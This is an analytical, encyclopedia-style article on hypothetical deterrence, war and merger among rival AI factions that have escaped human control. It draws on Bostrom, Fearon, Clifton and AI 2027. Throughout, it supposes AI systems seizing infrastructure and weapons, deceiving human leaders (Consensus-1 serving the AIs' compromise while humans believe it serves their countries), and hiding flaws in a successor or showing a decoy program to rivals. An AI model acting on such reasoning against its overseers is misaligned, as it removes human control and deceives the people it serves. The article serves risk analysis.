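# Stable Mutual Deterrence Among Rival AI Systems

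## What a standoff between AI factions would be

Stable mutual deterrence among rival AI systems is a hypothetical outcome in which several powerful AI systems with conflicting goals escape human control and then neither combine nor fight until one wins. They remain in a standoff because each expects that attacking a rival would fail or bring greater losses than gains. The usual analogy is the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. No AI systems are in this position today, so arguments for and against the idea rely mostly on models and analogy.

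Suppose one AI system, running as many copies, controls the data centres of one continent, along with the power stations, factories and weapons that keep them going. Another system with different aims controls the same kinds of things on another continent. Each wants energy, land and chips that the other holds. Either could wreck the other's data centres and power supply within a day. But each also has spare copies of itself, and enough weapons to ruin an attacker in return, hidden where the other cannot find them. So for years the two systems watch each other and perhaps trade a little, but neither attacks. They do not combine either, because each would have to disarm without being sure what the other would do next.

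### War, unification and standoff

An AI faction is one or more AI systems, with the hardware they control, that act on shared goals against rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses "superorganisms", groups of digital minds whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Copies of a single mind are the obvious candidates, but Bostrom considers the essential property to be every member's full commitment to a common goal. Differently built systems can therefore form one faction, and two copies of the same model can belong to rival factions if their goals have drifted apart.

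A standoff is a lasting state in which rival AI factions stay armed and separate, and neither attack each other nor merge. They are at war when at least one of them is using force against what another needs to survive. They unify when they become one decision-maker, by conquest or by agreement. Unification by agreement is a merger, which the factions could carry out by building a joint successor that serves both sides' goals.

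If everyone unifies, the result is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. If only two of three factions merge, there is no singleton, and a standoff between the two remaining parties can continue.

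A standoff can include limited fighting, though such cases are harder to classify. The United States and the Soviet Union fought each other's clients for decades without attacking each other's territory, and most people would still call this a standoff. AI factions would likewise be in a standoff if they fought through third parties, stole each other's data or sabotaged an outlying factory, as long as neither attacked what the other needed to survive and retaliate.

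A ceasefire is a standoff if each side would hold back even at full strength because it expects an attack to go badly. If both sides are rebuilding and plan to resume fighting when they are ready, the ceasefire is only a pause in the war. An outside observer may not be able to tell which it is for a long time. "Lasting" is a matter of degree, and the natural measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a standoff that has held so far will end.

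An arms-control treaty leaves the standoff in place if each party polices it for itself, by threatening to withdraw or retaliate, but ends the standoff if a common enforcer stronger than any signatory upholds it. Bostrom concludes in the 2014 book that an agency able to enforce rules about the vital security interests of rival powers would in effect have to be a singleton, even if the rivals designed it together. It would not need to look like a government. Bostrom had earlier allowed for a singleton that contains many different independent agents with their own goals, and even for one that is only a self-enforcing moral code, provided that the code coordinates behaviour across the whole world. Two AI factions could thus keep their territories and separate aims and still have unified, as long as neither could defy the common rules and get away with it.

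### Deterrence in the US-Soviet case

Deterrence means preventing an unwanted action, usually by a threat. *What Deters and Why (2018)*, a RAND study of how states discourage aggression, distinguishes it from compelling, or forcing someone to act. Hudson Institute's *The Decline of Deterrence* describes two methods: deterrence through denial convinces a rival that it is too unlikely to achieve its goals, and deterrence through punishment convinces it that it would lose more than it gained. American missiles aimed at Soviet cities threatened punishment, while air defences that could stop a bomber raid worked by denial. In practice, states mostly combine the two. Both work only through the potential attacker's beliefs, as the RAND study stresses, so a weapon the attacker does not suspect cannot deter it.

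Deterrence by punishment also requires that the victim can still retaliate after an attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the assumption, common among Western commentators in the 1950s, that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that such a bomber, even dispersed and heavily sheltered, would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. Deterrence therefore called for "a capability to strike second", which he described in a 1960 Air & Space Forces Magazine article, *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, as the ability to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack. Counting weapons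 does not establish this capability, because a small hidden arsenal may have much more second-strike value than a large one parked in the open.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. The Defense Post (2024) summarises Wohlstetter as reasoning that the more vulnerable the American deterrent was, the more tempted an enemy would be to risk a nuclear attack in a confrontation. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a chronology of the arms race, treats 1953 to 1961 as a "delicate balance", in which each side could launch a first strike that would preclude retaliation. In a crisis, each government therefore had reason to fire first and to fear that the other would do the same. The chronology dates mutual deterrence from 1968, by which time both sides had a secure second strike and firing first could no longer prevent devastating retaliation.

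A standoff that is stable in a crisis can still break down slowly as power shifts between the factions. Even without a crisis, the declining side may start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Both sides might prefer a deal in which the rising side promises not to exploit its future strength, but the rising side may have no way to bind itself to that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can make the deal fail. If power shifts far enough, one faction gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat all rivals with acceptable losses, and the others can no longer deter it.

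### What the scenario assumes

It assumes several AI systems of similar strength. They need not be equal, but none may have a decisive strategic advantage, and this is far from guaranteed, because the first system to become powerful has a reason to disable the others while they are weak. Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, made a simple model of that race in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. Let *AT* be the time the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, *DT* the time the second needs to put up a defence, and *LT* the time by which the second lags behind. The first AI ends up alone whenever

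*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The model favours the attacker because the defender starts later and must still build its defence. If this lag probably runs to months while attacks and defences take days, the example probabilities that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign give at least a 92% chance of a single survivor. If the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, the chance falls to about 0.3%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they do make a provisional case that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag is also longer than the attack. If either is true, only one AI would survive. The model assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and it shows when a second AI survives. It doesn't show whether the two would then fight endlessly or settle into an armed peace.

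The factions' goals must also conflict. Bostrom counts agents that have converged on fundamentally the same values as a single agency, so AI systems that all wanted the same thing would amount to a singleton even without an agreement. Factions' goals conflict, even without hostility, if their plans require the same energy and material.

The last assumption is that humans have no effective control. People may still be alive, perhaps billions of them, but no government can switch the factions off, disarm them or tell them what to do. This separates the scenario from deterrence between states that own AI, where officials decide whether to attack and AI is one of their weapons or the prize they are racing for. Some proposals, for example, would have states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Findings about states apply only partly to AI factions. *What Deters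 and Why* explicitly analyses state behaviour, and the people who run states fear for their lives and their cities. An AI faction might value its parts quite differently.

### The idea in the literature

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* is the classic treatment of a world with several superintelligent powers. He starts from a scenario associated with the economist Robin Hanson, with cheap digital minds, little regulation and strong property rights, and asks what would happen to wages and population. He discusses military rivalry only towards the end, when he considers how such a world might still turn into a singleton.

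A second technological transition could end a standoff. Two projects might become superintelligent a few days apart, with progress slow enough that the gap gives the leader no decisive advantage. But research would then run thousands or millions of times faster than before, so the next major breakthrough might take days, hours or minutes, and a lead of a few days might be enough to win outright. This effect disappears if discoveries also reach the rival that much faster, for instance through espionage. Bostrom adds that the leader might have little to fear from retaliation, because even if nine-tenths of its digital minds were killed, it could restore them at once from backups.

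Backups are a serious problem for the nuclear analogy, since deterrence by punishment requires a threat to something the attacker cannot bear to lose. But backups also make a defender harder to disarm, and a threat against the hardware that every copy depends on might still have some deterrent effect.

The other route is a treaty. The gains from avoiding wars and arms races would be large, but the powers would have to verify compliance, enforce the terms and agree on how to divide the benefits. Bostrom thinks that superintelligent negotiators would be much better than humans at designing an enforcer they could all trust, and that a singleton might arise by treaty almost immediately. He writes that if they reached no agreement, some form of fighting might follow, which would either end in victory for one side or go on indefinitely. He does not include an armed peace among these possibilities.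 He allows that a multipolar world might be stable, but says little in the chapter about what would keep it stable.

Other writers have filled in only part of this gap. *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, cautions that the book's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably does not reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important, and names Hanson as perhaps the most vocal advocate of the opposing view. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, still finds that most discussion, at least until recently, has assumed a singleton. The essay's alternative is a "stable-ish equilibrium", or at least a long period, with large numbers of AIs of roughly equivalent power, which would involve many more parties than a standoff between two or three armed camps.

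The word "multipolar" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In international relations, a multipolar system has three or more main powers, and a system with two, like that of the Cold War, is bipolar. AI writers use "multipolar" for anything short of a singleton. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry in the wiki of a forum for discussing AI risk, applies it to any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. A standoff between two AI factions is multipolar in that loose sense and bipolar in the stricter one. The stricter usage is worth keeping because alliances between rivals against another rival are possible only when there are at least three.

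*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post mainly about nations, sorts the possible results of the transition to advanced AI into unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. In the unipolar outcome one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future, and in the multipolar outcome no nation has one until at least the end of the century. By the author's rough personal estimates, the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome with probability 2/3 and avoids catastrophe in 1/4 of those cases, and it tries for a multipolar outcome with probability 1/3 and avoids catastrophe in 3/4 of those. This gives about 17% for a unipolar outcome, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for catastrophe, most of it from failed attempts at the unipolar outcome.

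None of these figures is a separate estimate for a standoff between AI factions. In a footnote, the author says that AI systems might reach unipolar or multipolar outcomes of their own after humanity has been destroyed or disempowered, and counts all of those outcomes as existential catastrophe. The 58% therefore includes a standoff between AI factions, whether all humans have died or billions are living under it.

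## Why rivals might prefer an armed peace to war

War destroys things that both sides want. If two AI factions knew roughly how a war between them would turn out, they could divide the disputed energy, land and chips to reflect that outcome, and each would end up with more than it could expect from fighting. The standard treatment of this idea is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when some settlement would spare both of them the losses. Its historical evidence comes from states, but its model assumes only two parties that want the same things and can hurt each other.

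### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize that they can split in any proportion. If they go to war, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, measured as fractions of the prize. For parties that neither like nor dislike risk, war is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer peace whenever A's share *x* satisfies

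*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever war costs anything at all.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, could fight over a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 30 by fighting, whoever wins. A then expects 60 − 30 = 30 from war and B expects 40 − 30 = 10, so any division that gives A between 30 and 90 is better for both. If they already hold 50 each, neither has a reason to attack, although A is stronger. If each side would lose only 5 by fighting, the range shrinks to between 55 and 65, and A would rather fight than keep its 50. A credible threat of retaliation increases the expected losses from war, which widens the range and makes it more likely to include the existing division.

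Peace can be unfair even when the range is wide. Fearon considers the case in which A can seize whatever it likes and B must then accept the loss or go to war. If A knows how much B would lose by fighting, it takes nearly as much as B will accept without going to war. In the example, A takes almost 90, and B accepts this because it expects only 10 from war.

The model also measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. A faction might lose half its data centres and still consider the loss small if victory gave it long-term control of everything its rival held. The physical damage from a war is therefore a poor guide to the width of the range.

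### Why rational rivals might still fight

Fearon finds private information and commitment problems convincing as explanations for war between rational parties. He accepts a third explanation, indivisible stakes, as logically possible but rarely important. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, Clifton adds miscoordination as a separate cause.

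**Private information.** A faction knows its own weapons and its own tolerance for losses better than its rival does. Suppose that in the example A cannot tell whether war would cost B 30 or only 5. B would accept a demand for just under 65 in either case, but would accept one for just under 90 only if its costs were high. If B rejects the larger demand and fights, A can expect 30. A still does better on average by making the larger demand if it thinks there is more than a 58% chance that B's costs are high. A could therefore rationally accept up to a 42% risk of war, even though both sides agree on who would probably win.

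Disagreement about who would win can also leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, and war would leave each of them 30 worse off, win or lose. If A is 80% sure of victory and B is 85% sure, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, for a total of 105.

Talking may not help, because B would like A to think it is willing to fight even if it is not. A therefore learns nothing from B's claim. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal carries information only if a less determined party would hesitate to send it, and such signals, like mobilising troops, can themselves cause a war.

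Some strengths also lose their value once a rival learns of them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by explaining how it planned to fight, which would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI faction that had found a flaw in its rival's software would have the same problem, because the rival could fix the flaw as soon as it knew about it.

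Rivals have a **commitment problem** when they cannot rely on each other to keep a deal, even if they know everything about each other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Repeated dealings do not solve this, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate later.

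Let *f* be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *s* its chance if B does. A must get more than *f* − *a* to refrain from attacking, and B will refrain only if A gets less than *s* + *b*. A stable division therefore exists only if

*f* − *s* < *a* + *b*.

With costs of 30 each, no division would be safe if going first shifted A's odds by at least 60 percentage points. With costs of 5 each, a shift of 10 points would be enough. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced this extreme case, even in 1914, and thinks that first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of safe divisions and so aggravate other problems. AI factions able to disable each other's systems within minutes might come closer to the extreme case than European armies did, but this depends on technology nobody has yet seen in use.

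Preventive war is another commitment problem, and a related one arises when the prize is a source of power. Powell (2006) includes in this category disputes such as the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where a settlement affects each side's later bargaining strength. Much of what AI factions would want from each other fits this description. Chips and power stations are useful for almost any goal, but factions would also use them to fight, so a faction that gives up a tenth of its data centres to keep the peace may soon face a demand for another tenth.

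**Indivisible stakes.** If the parties cannot split the prize, there may be no available settlement that both prefer to war. For example, a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that parties can usually make side payments, link the dispute to another one, or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts.

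Powell disputes the claim that an indivisible prize leaves rivals with no settlement they would both prefer to war. Clifton's example of two countries that both want a holy site suggests that the difficulty is again a commitment problem. They could hold a lottery for the site, but the loser would have no reason to give it up unless something bound it to the result. Indivisibility may matter little for AI factions anyway, because they can divide energy, land and computing power quite finely.

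**Miscoordination.** A wide bargaining range contains many settlements, and the parties disagree about which is best. Suppose A will settle for nothing less than 70 and B refuses to let A have more than 50. They fight, although both would have done better at 60. Each demand may have been sensible given what that party expected the other to accept, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each expects the other to swerve. The danger grows if the parties commit to their demands before learning each other's.

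Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, but he is discussing a game in which both sides favour the same outcome, so a short conversation could settle it. Parties dividing something between them want different outcomes, and each has a reason to hold out.

Clifton argues that these causes cover every war between agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases. Suppose the agents have no secrets. If they can make promises conditional on each other's promises and can draw lots together, game theory shows that every efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from it on its own. Without secrets, therefore, war can be unavoidable only if the agents cannot make such promises or cannot draw lots together.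 Secrets are another possible cause. Even when a peaceful equilibrium exists, rational agents may not find it. The argument would not cover a faction whose members had conflicting goals, or one that made mistakes.

### Preferences that make war cheap

The causes above explain wars that leave every party worse off than some settlement would have. Clifton also considers agents that would lose little by going to war.

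Spite is the simplest example. Suppose A counts every unit that B loses as half a unit gained for itself. A still loses 30 from war, but B's loss of 30 is now worth 15 to A, so A's net loss is 15. Each unit A takes from B in a peaceful division is also worth more to A, because B has one less. With both effects, A insists on more than 50 in the original example, instead of accepting anything above 30. If B is equally spiteful, both prefer peace only when A's share is between 50 and 70. No division satisfies both if each cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain.

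A taste for risk has a similar effect. Fearon's result assumes that a party likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If each party's satisfaction instead rises with the square of its share, half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. With the same 60% odds, and each side's losses from fighting equal to 30% of the value of the whole prize, the range narrows to roughly 55 to 68. If those losses are 20%, no division satisfies both. Fearon thinks that few state leaders have been this fond of gambling, because most want to keep the power they have. An AI faction might have such preferences if its goal required nearly all of the available resources and it had little use for a smaller share.

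Clifton considers it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing it values in a war. Such an agent might, for instance, care only about harming its rival, or prefer punishing it forever to accepting any settlement but its own favourite. Milder forms of these preferences are more plausible. If developers select AI systems for doing better than their opponents, rather than for doing well, a system could gain by harming an opponent even if it also harmed itself somewhat. Even mild spite would make it easier for secrecy, distrust or miscoordination to lead to war, because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

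### How AI rivals might differ from states

Some features of AI could make these problems easier to solve. Clifton suggests that AGIs might let each other inspect copies of themselves to prove their intentions. But early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they could give such proof, in which case they would bargain little better than humans do. A faction that could redesign itself to be more transparent might also delay doing so, because the work would take time and resources while its rival was building weapons. Even very advanced AI civilisations might be so complex that a rival could tell how willing they were to fight only by running a computationally demanding simulation of them.

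Partial progress could even do harm. For example, an AI system that becomes somewhat better at committing itself to threats may make more threats and therefore carry out more of them.

Goldstein, one of the philosophers behind the polarity model, applies the same bargaining model to war between humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* The paper considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger party would have little to lose by fighting and the model would no longer be useful. It argues that three causes of war would be especially strong in this case. One is that humans and AI systems would struggle to agree on who would win, since AI capabilities are difficult to measure, the war would be unlike any before it, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. Another is that AI systems might gain power quickly and in jumps, which would undermine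 any bargain.

The remaining cause is a shortage of focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a border or a rule against bombing cities. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. He treats this as a commitment problem, though it fits Clifton's category of miscoordination just as well.

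Two AI factions would share some of these difficulties, since their weapons would be untried and each would struggle to assess the other. But if they were built in similar ways, they might interpret the evidence similarly, and they would have more in common on which to base rules. Both would depend on data centres and power supplies, so a mutual understanding that these were off limits could stop a small clash from growing. On this point, Goldstein's argument gives less reason to expect war between AI factions than between AI and humans.

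### The price of staying armed

In Fearon's basic model, peace uses no resources. In a standoff, both sides have to keep spending resources on weapons, sensors, hidden reserves and guards, and both would be better off if they kept the same division and disarmed. They stay armed because neither can trust the other to disarm. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom describe peace agreements as incomplete contracts that are hard to enforce. An armed peace is therefore wasteful for much the same reasons as war, and the factions have to choose between them.

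*Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell, 1993) models two states that repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms, how much to spend on what they actually value, and whether to attack. Powell found conditions sufficient for an equilibrium in which neither ever attacks. A lasting armed peace is therefore consistent with rational behaviour on both sides, though a given pair of rivals may not meet those conditions.

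Peace can also cost more than war. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), a set of lecture notes, lists the costs of peace alongside secrecy, commitment problems and indivisibility as reasons rational parties might fight. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) develops the argument. It treats arms races, sanctions and proxy conflicts as partial substitutes for war, and argues that rivals who cannot reach a good bargain go to war when war is the cheapest of these options. Coe attributes the Iraq War to the cost of arming and the American War of Independence to the cost of paying tribute. Historians offer other interpretations of these wars, but Coe's do show that a war can leave both sides better off, in expectation, than the peace available to them.

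A simple example shows how much rivals can devote to arms before war becomes the better choice. Suppose two equally strong factions each control half of total output. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking it all, but the war destroys 30% of output. The expected return from war is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If each side devotes a share *g* of total output to arms, peace is worth 0.5 − *g*, and it beats war only if *g* is less than 0.15. A faction that has to devote more than 15% of total output, or 30% of its own, to arms would do better to attack.

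If war destroyed only 10% of output, the limit would fall to 5%. Some technologies may lower the limit in this way by making war less destructive. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) found that when attack already has the advantage, a further shift in its favour tends to make wars shorter, more decisive and less destructive. That is an improvement for rivals already at war, but it makes war more attractive to rivals deciding whether to go on paying for peace.

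### Patience and the arms bill

The 15% limit assumes that the damage from war is permanent. Factions could rebuild after a war, however, whereas in a standoff they would have to spend on arms every year for as long as it lasted. *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019) notes that war can be destructive, but that once there is a winner nobody has to arm in later periods. The recurring arms spending can aptly be called a "cost of anarchy", after the title of *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), since the factions spend it only because no authority stands above them.

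How much this matters depends on patience. Let *δ* be the value a faction places on a unit of output next year compared with one this year, so that *δ* = 0.99 means it discounts the future by about 1% a year. Suppose that war reduces output by 30% for *n* years, counting any weapons used up in the fighting, and that the winner then has everything, undamaged and with no need for arms. War is worth 0.35 a year at first and 0.5 a year after recovery. Averaged over all future years, with later ones counting for less, this comes to 0.5 − 0.15(1 − *δ*ⁿ). Peace is better only if

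*g* < 0.15(1 − *δ*ⁿ).

The table gives the largest arms bill that each faction would tolerate, as a percentage of total output.

| Yearly discount factor *δ* | Recovery in 1 year | Recovery in 10 years | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 9.8% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 0.15% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 0.015% | 0.15% | 15% |

Fearon's 1995 article contains a similar result. In a version of the model with many periods, the most A can demand without provoking a war falls from *p* + *b* to *p* + *b*(1 − *δ*), because B weighs a one-time loss from war against an endless stream of benefits.

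In this example, patience favours war, although people often assume it favours peace because a patient party has more future to lose. An AI faction that does not age, and can pass its goals on to its successors unchanged, might discount the future far less than any human government. It might also recover quickly from a war, given the backups that Bostrom describes, but it would still have to replace its hardware. A faction with both advantages would prefer war to almost any continuing arms spending.

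That conclusion depends heavily on the faction's attitude to risk. In the example, it is indifferent between a certain half of the future and an even chance of all of it. Suppose instead that its satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so that the second half is worth less to it than the first. It will then accept arms spending of up to 25% of total output rather than risk elimination in a war, even if it is almost perfectly patient and the war damage is trivial.

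Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that a peaceful settlement also lets the two sides keep trading, while war ends that trade. The gains from trade recur every year, as the cost of weapons does, so they don't shrink relative to that cost when a faction is more patient. If trade is worth more to each faction than its weapons cost, even a very patient, risk-neutral faction does better at peace.

The example also assumes that somebody wins. Suppose instead that retaliation is so effective that each side has only a 20% chance of winning, and that in the other 60% of cases the war permanently ruins both. War is then worth at most 0.2 a year to each side, and a patient, risk-neutral faction would spend up to 30% of total output on arms before it preferred to attack. To deter such a faction, a rival has to threaten to reduce the faction's chance of ever enjoying a victory, because damage that the winner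 could repair in a few years would deter it very little.

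## Why rivals might not merge

Two factions in a standoff spend money every year on weapons that neither would need if it could trust the other. A merger would end that expense without a war. Some writers expect AI systems to merge because, unlike human rivals, they could build a joint successor. Sceptics mostly accept that a merger would benefit both sides, but doubt that either could rule out a trick.

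### How a merger would work

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and guess at what the other is hiding. Companies that merge avoid some of this, but then have to manage people with aims of their own. Two AIs could escape both kinds of cost by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, and giving it everything they own. Such a deal is now often called a value handshake, and it has four steps:

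1. The factions agree on a compromise between their goals.
2. They design a successor that will pursue the compromise.
3. Each checks the design and watches the construction.
4. Both transfer their hardware, weapons and information to the successor, in step with each other, and shut down.

*Value Handshakes*, a LessWrong wiki entry, quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, they might replace themselves with a successor that makes the two products in a 60-40 mix. The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited better, and a third party could not play the two sides off against each other.

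Maximising a weighted average with 60-40 weights may not produce a 60-40 mix, however. Suppose there are 100 units of metal, and each makes one paperclip or one thumbtack. Let *p* be the number of paperclips and *t* the number of thumbtacks. A successor that maximises 0.6*p* + 0.4*t* makes 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks, because each paperclip counts for more. One that maximises 0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log *t* makes 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. The factions therefore have to agree on the formula as well as the weights, since a careless choice could leave the weaker side with nothing.

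The best-known fictional merger is in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. By 2029, one AI system in effect runs the American arms build-up and another runs the Chinese one. To avoid fighting each other, the two systems propose a treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two systems' goals, although human leaders believe it will serve both countries.

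### What each side gains and risks

Suppose A produces 60 units of output a year and B produces 40, and each spends 10 on arms. This leaves A with 50 for its own goals and B with 30. A merged successor with no rivals could spend all 100 on their goals. If it devotes 60 to A's goals and 40 to B's, each side gains 10 a year, and any split that gives A's goals between 50 and 70 is better for both than the standoff.

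But the successor might serve only one faction. Let *q* be a faction's estimate of the chance that the successor will serve only its rival. A prefers the 60-40 merger to the standoff only if 60(1 − *q*) is more than 50, so *q* must be below about 17%. For B the limit is 25%. If each side spends only 1 unit on arms instead of 10, both need more confidence in the merger, because it would save them much less and they would lose even more if betrayed. The limits then fall to about 1.7% for A and 2.5% for B.

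These limits assume that the standoff would otherwise last forever. Factions would accept more risk to get out of it if they expected it to end in a ruinous war, and less if they disliked gambling. If A's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, its limit with an arms bill of 10 is about 9% instead of 17%.

### Checking the successor

A faction can show its rival one program and run another. Dai thought a merger would largely avoid this problem because each side would need to verify only the new AI, while it is being built, which seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Both sides could watch the chips being installed and the files being loaded onto them.

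This would establish which program was running, but the factions also need to know what the program will do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a short post, doubts that future AIs will have explicit goal functions that they could merge. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Today's leading systems are neural networks with vast numbers of learned parameters, and nobody can yet reliably infer a system's goals from them. Two factions built this way could confirm that their successor had exactly the parameters they had agreed on and still be wrong about how it would behave.

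*AI 2027* assumes this problem has been solved by the time of the deal, because anyone who can make a superintelligent AI follow a written specification can make one follow a treaty. That is plausible, and a faction would want the same skill for designing its own next version.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen is less confident, because an AI's values may be too entangled with the rest of its design to extract and build into another system. He intuitively estimates about a 90% chance that the American system would need over a year to transplant its values with more than 99% accuracy, and the factions might not have that long. Gatlen also points out that the less capable AI could not tell whether the more capable one had hidden a flaw in the successor. He likens this to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot recognise a bad car will pay less for all of them. The weaker AI would demand extra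 compensation for the risk, perhaps more than the stronger one would offer. Deterrence does not require the two sides to be so equally skilled, since a less intelligent faction with enough surviving weapons can still deter a cleverer one.

### Programs that read each other's code

Factions might not need a successor if they could bind themselves by showing each other their code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this as a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

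The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In an ordinary one-off game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that both submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee found this kind of cooperation in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

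CliqueBot is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) introduced DupocBot, which bases its choice on the other program's behaviour instead. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

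Two DupocBots can cooperate with each other even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find that proof when the permitted proof length is large enough.

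Other programs simulate their opponents. One discussed in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies its action. The opponent may simulate the first program in turn, but the chain ends after 1/*ε* steps on average. This works even if the opponent's program is hard to interpret, but it requires a copy that can be run.

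All these results depend on mutual access. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this a strong assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In practice, an AI may be able to question another without seeing its internal parameters. The paper therefore models programs that receive only partial information about each other. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. Rivals could thus benefit from partial inspection, but transparency does not guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

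The model also assumes that the program a faction displays is the one that chooses its move. An AI faction could display a peaceful program while a different one controlled its missiles, so inspectors would have to examine its hardware as well as its code. The faction might refuse, because full access would show its rival where to attack. The factions could instead let copies of themselves inspect each other, as Clifton suggests, and have the copies report only the information needed for a bargain. Both sides would still have to be sure that the copies were genuine and that no other information leaked.

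### Hidden reserves and the handover

Even if the factions trust the successor's design, they still have to give up their weapons. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of hardware and transfer it to the successor at the same rate. *AI 2027* considers what happens if one side defects when the transfer is 30% complete. If A defects then, its remaining 70 units face 130: the 30 it has already transferred and B's original 100. Before the transfer, the forces were 100 to 100. If the successor is honest, betrayal therefore becomes less attractive as the handover goes on.

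If A has secretly made the successor loyal to itself, the same calculation favours A. Once 30% has been transferred, A controls its own 100 units and 30 of B's, while B has only 70. B might try to protect itself by keeping a few hidden missiles until the end while it watched how the successor behaved. But a successor loyal to A would have good reason to behave well until B gave up the last of them.

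Replacing chips could also create openings for attack, because it takes some of them out of service. A faction with half its defences offline for a day might tempt a rival to strike. Doing this in small steps, with the factions taking turns, would limit the exposure. As with the gunslingers, the handover stays safe only while the advantage of striking first is smaller than the factions' combined losses from war.

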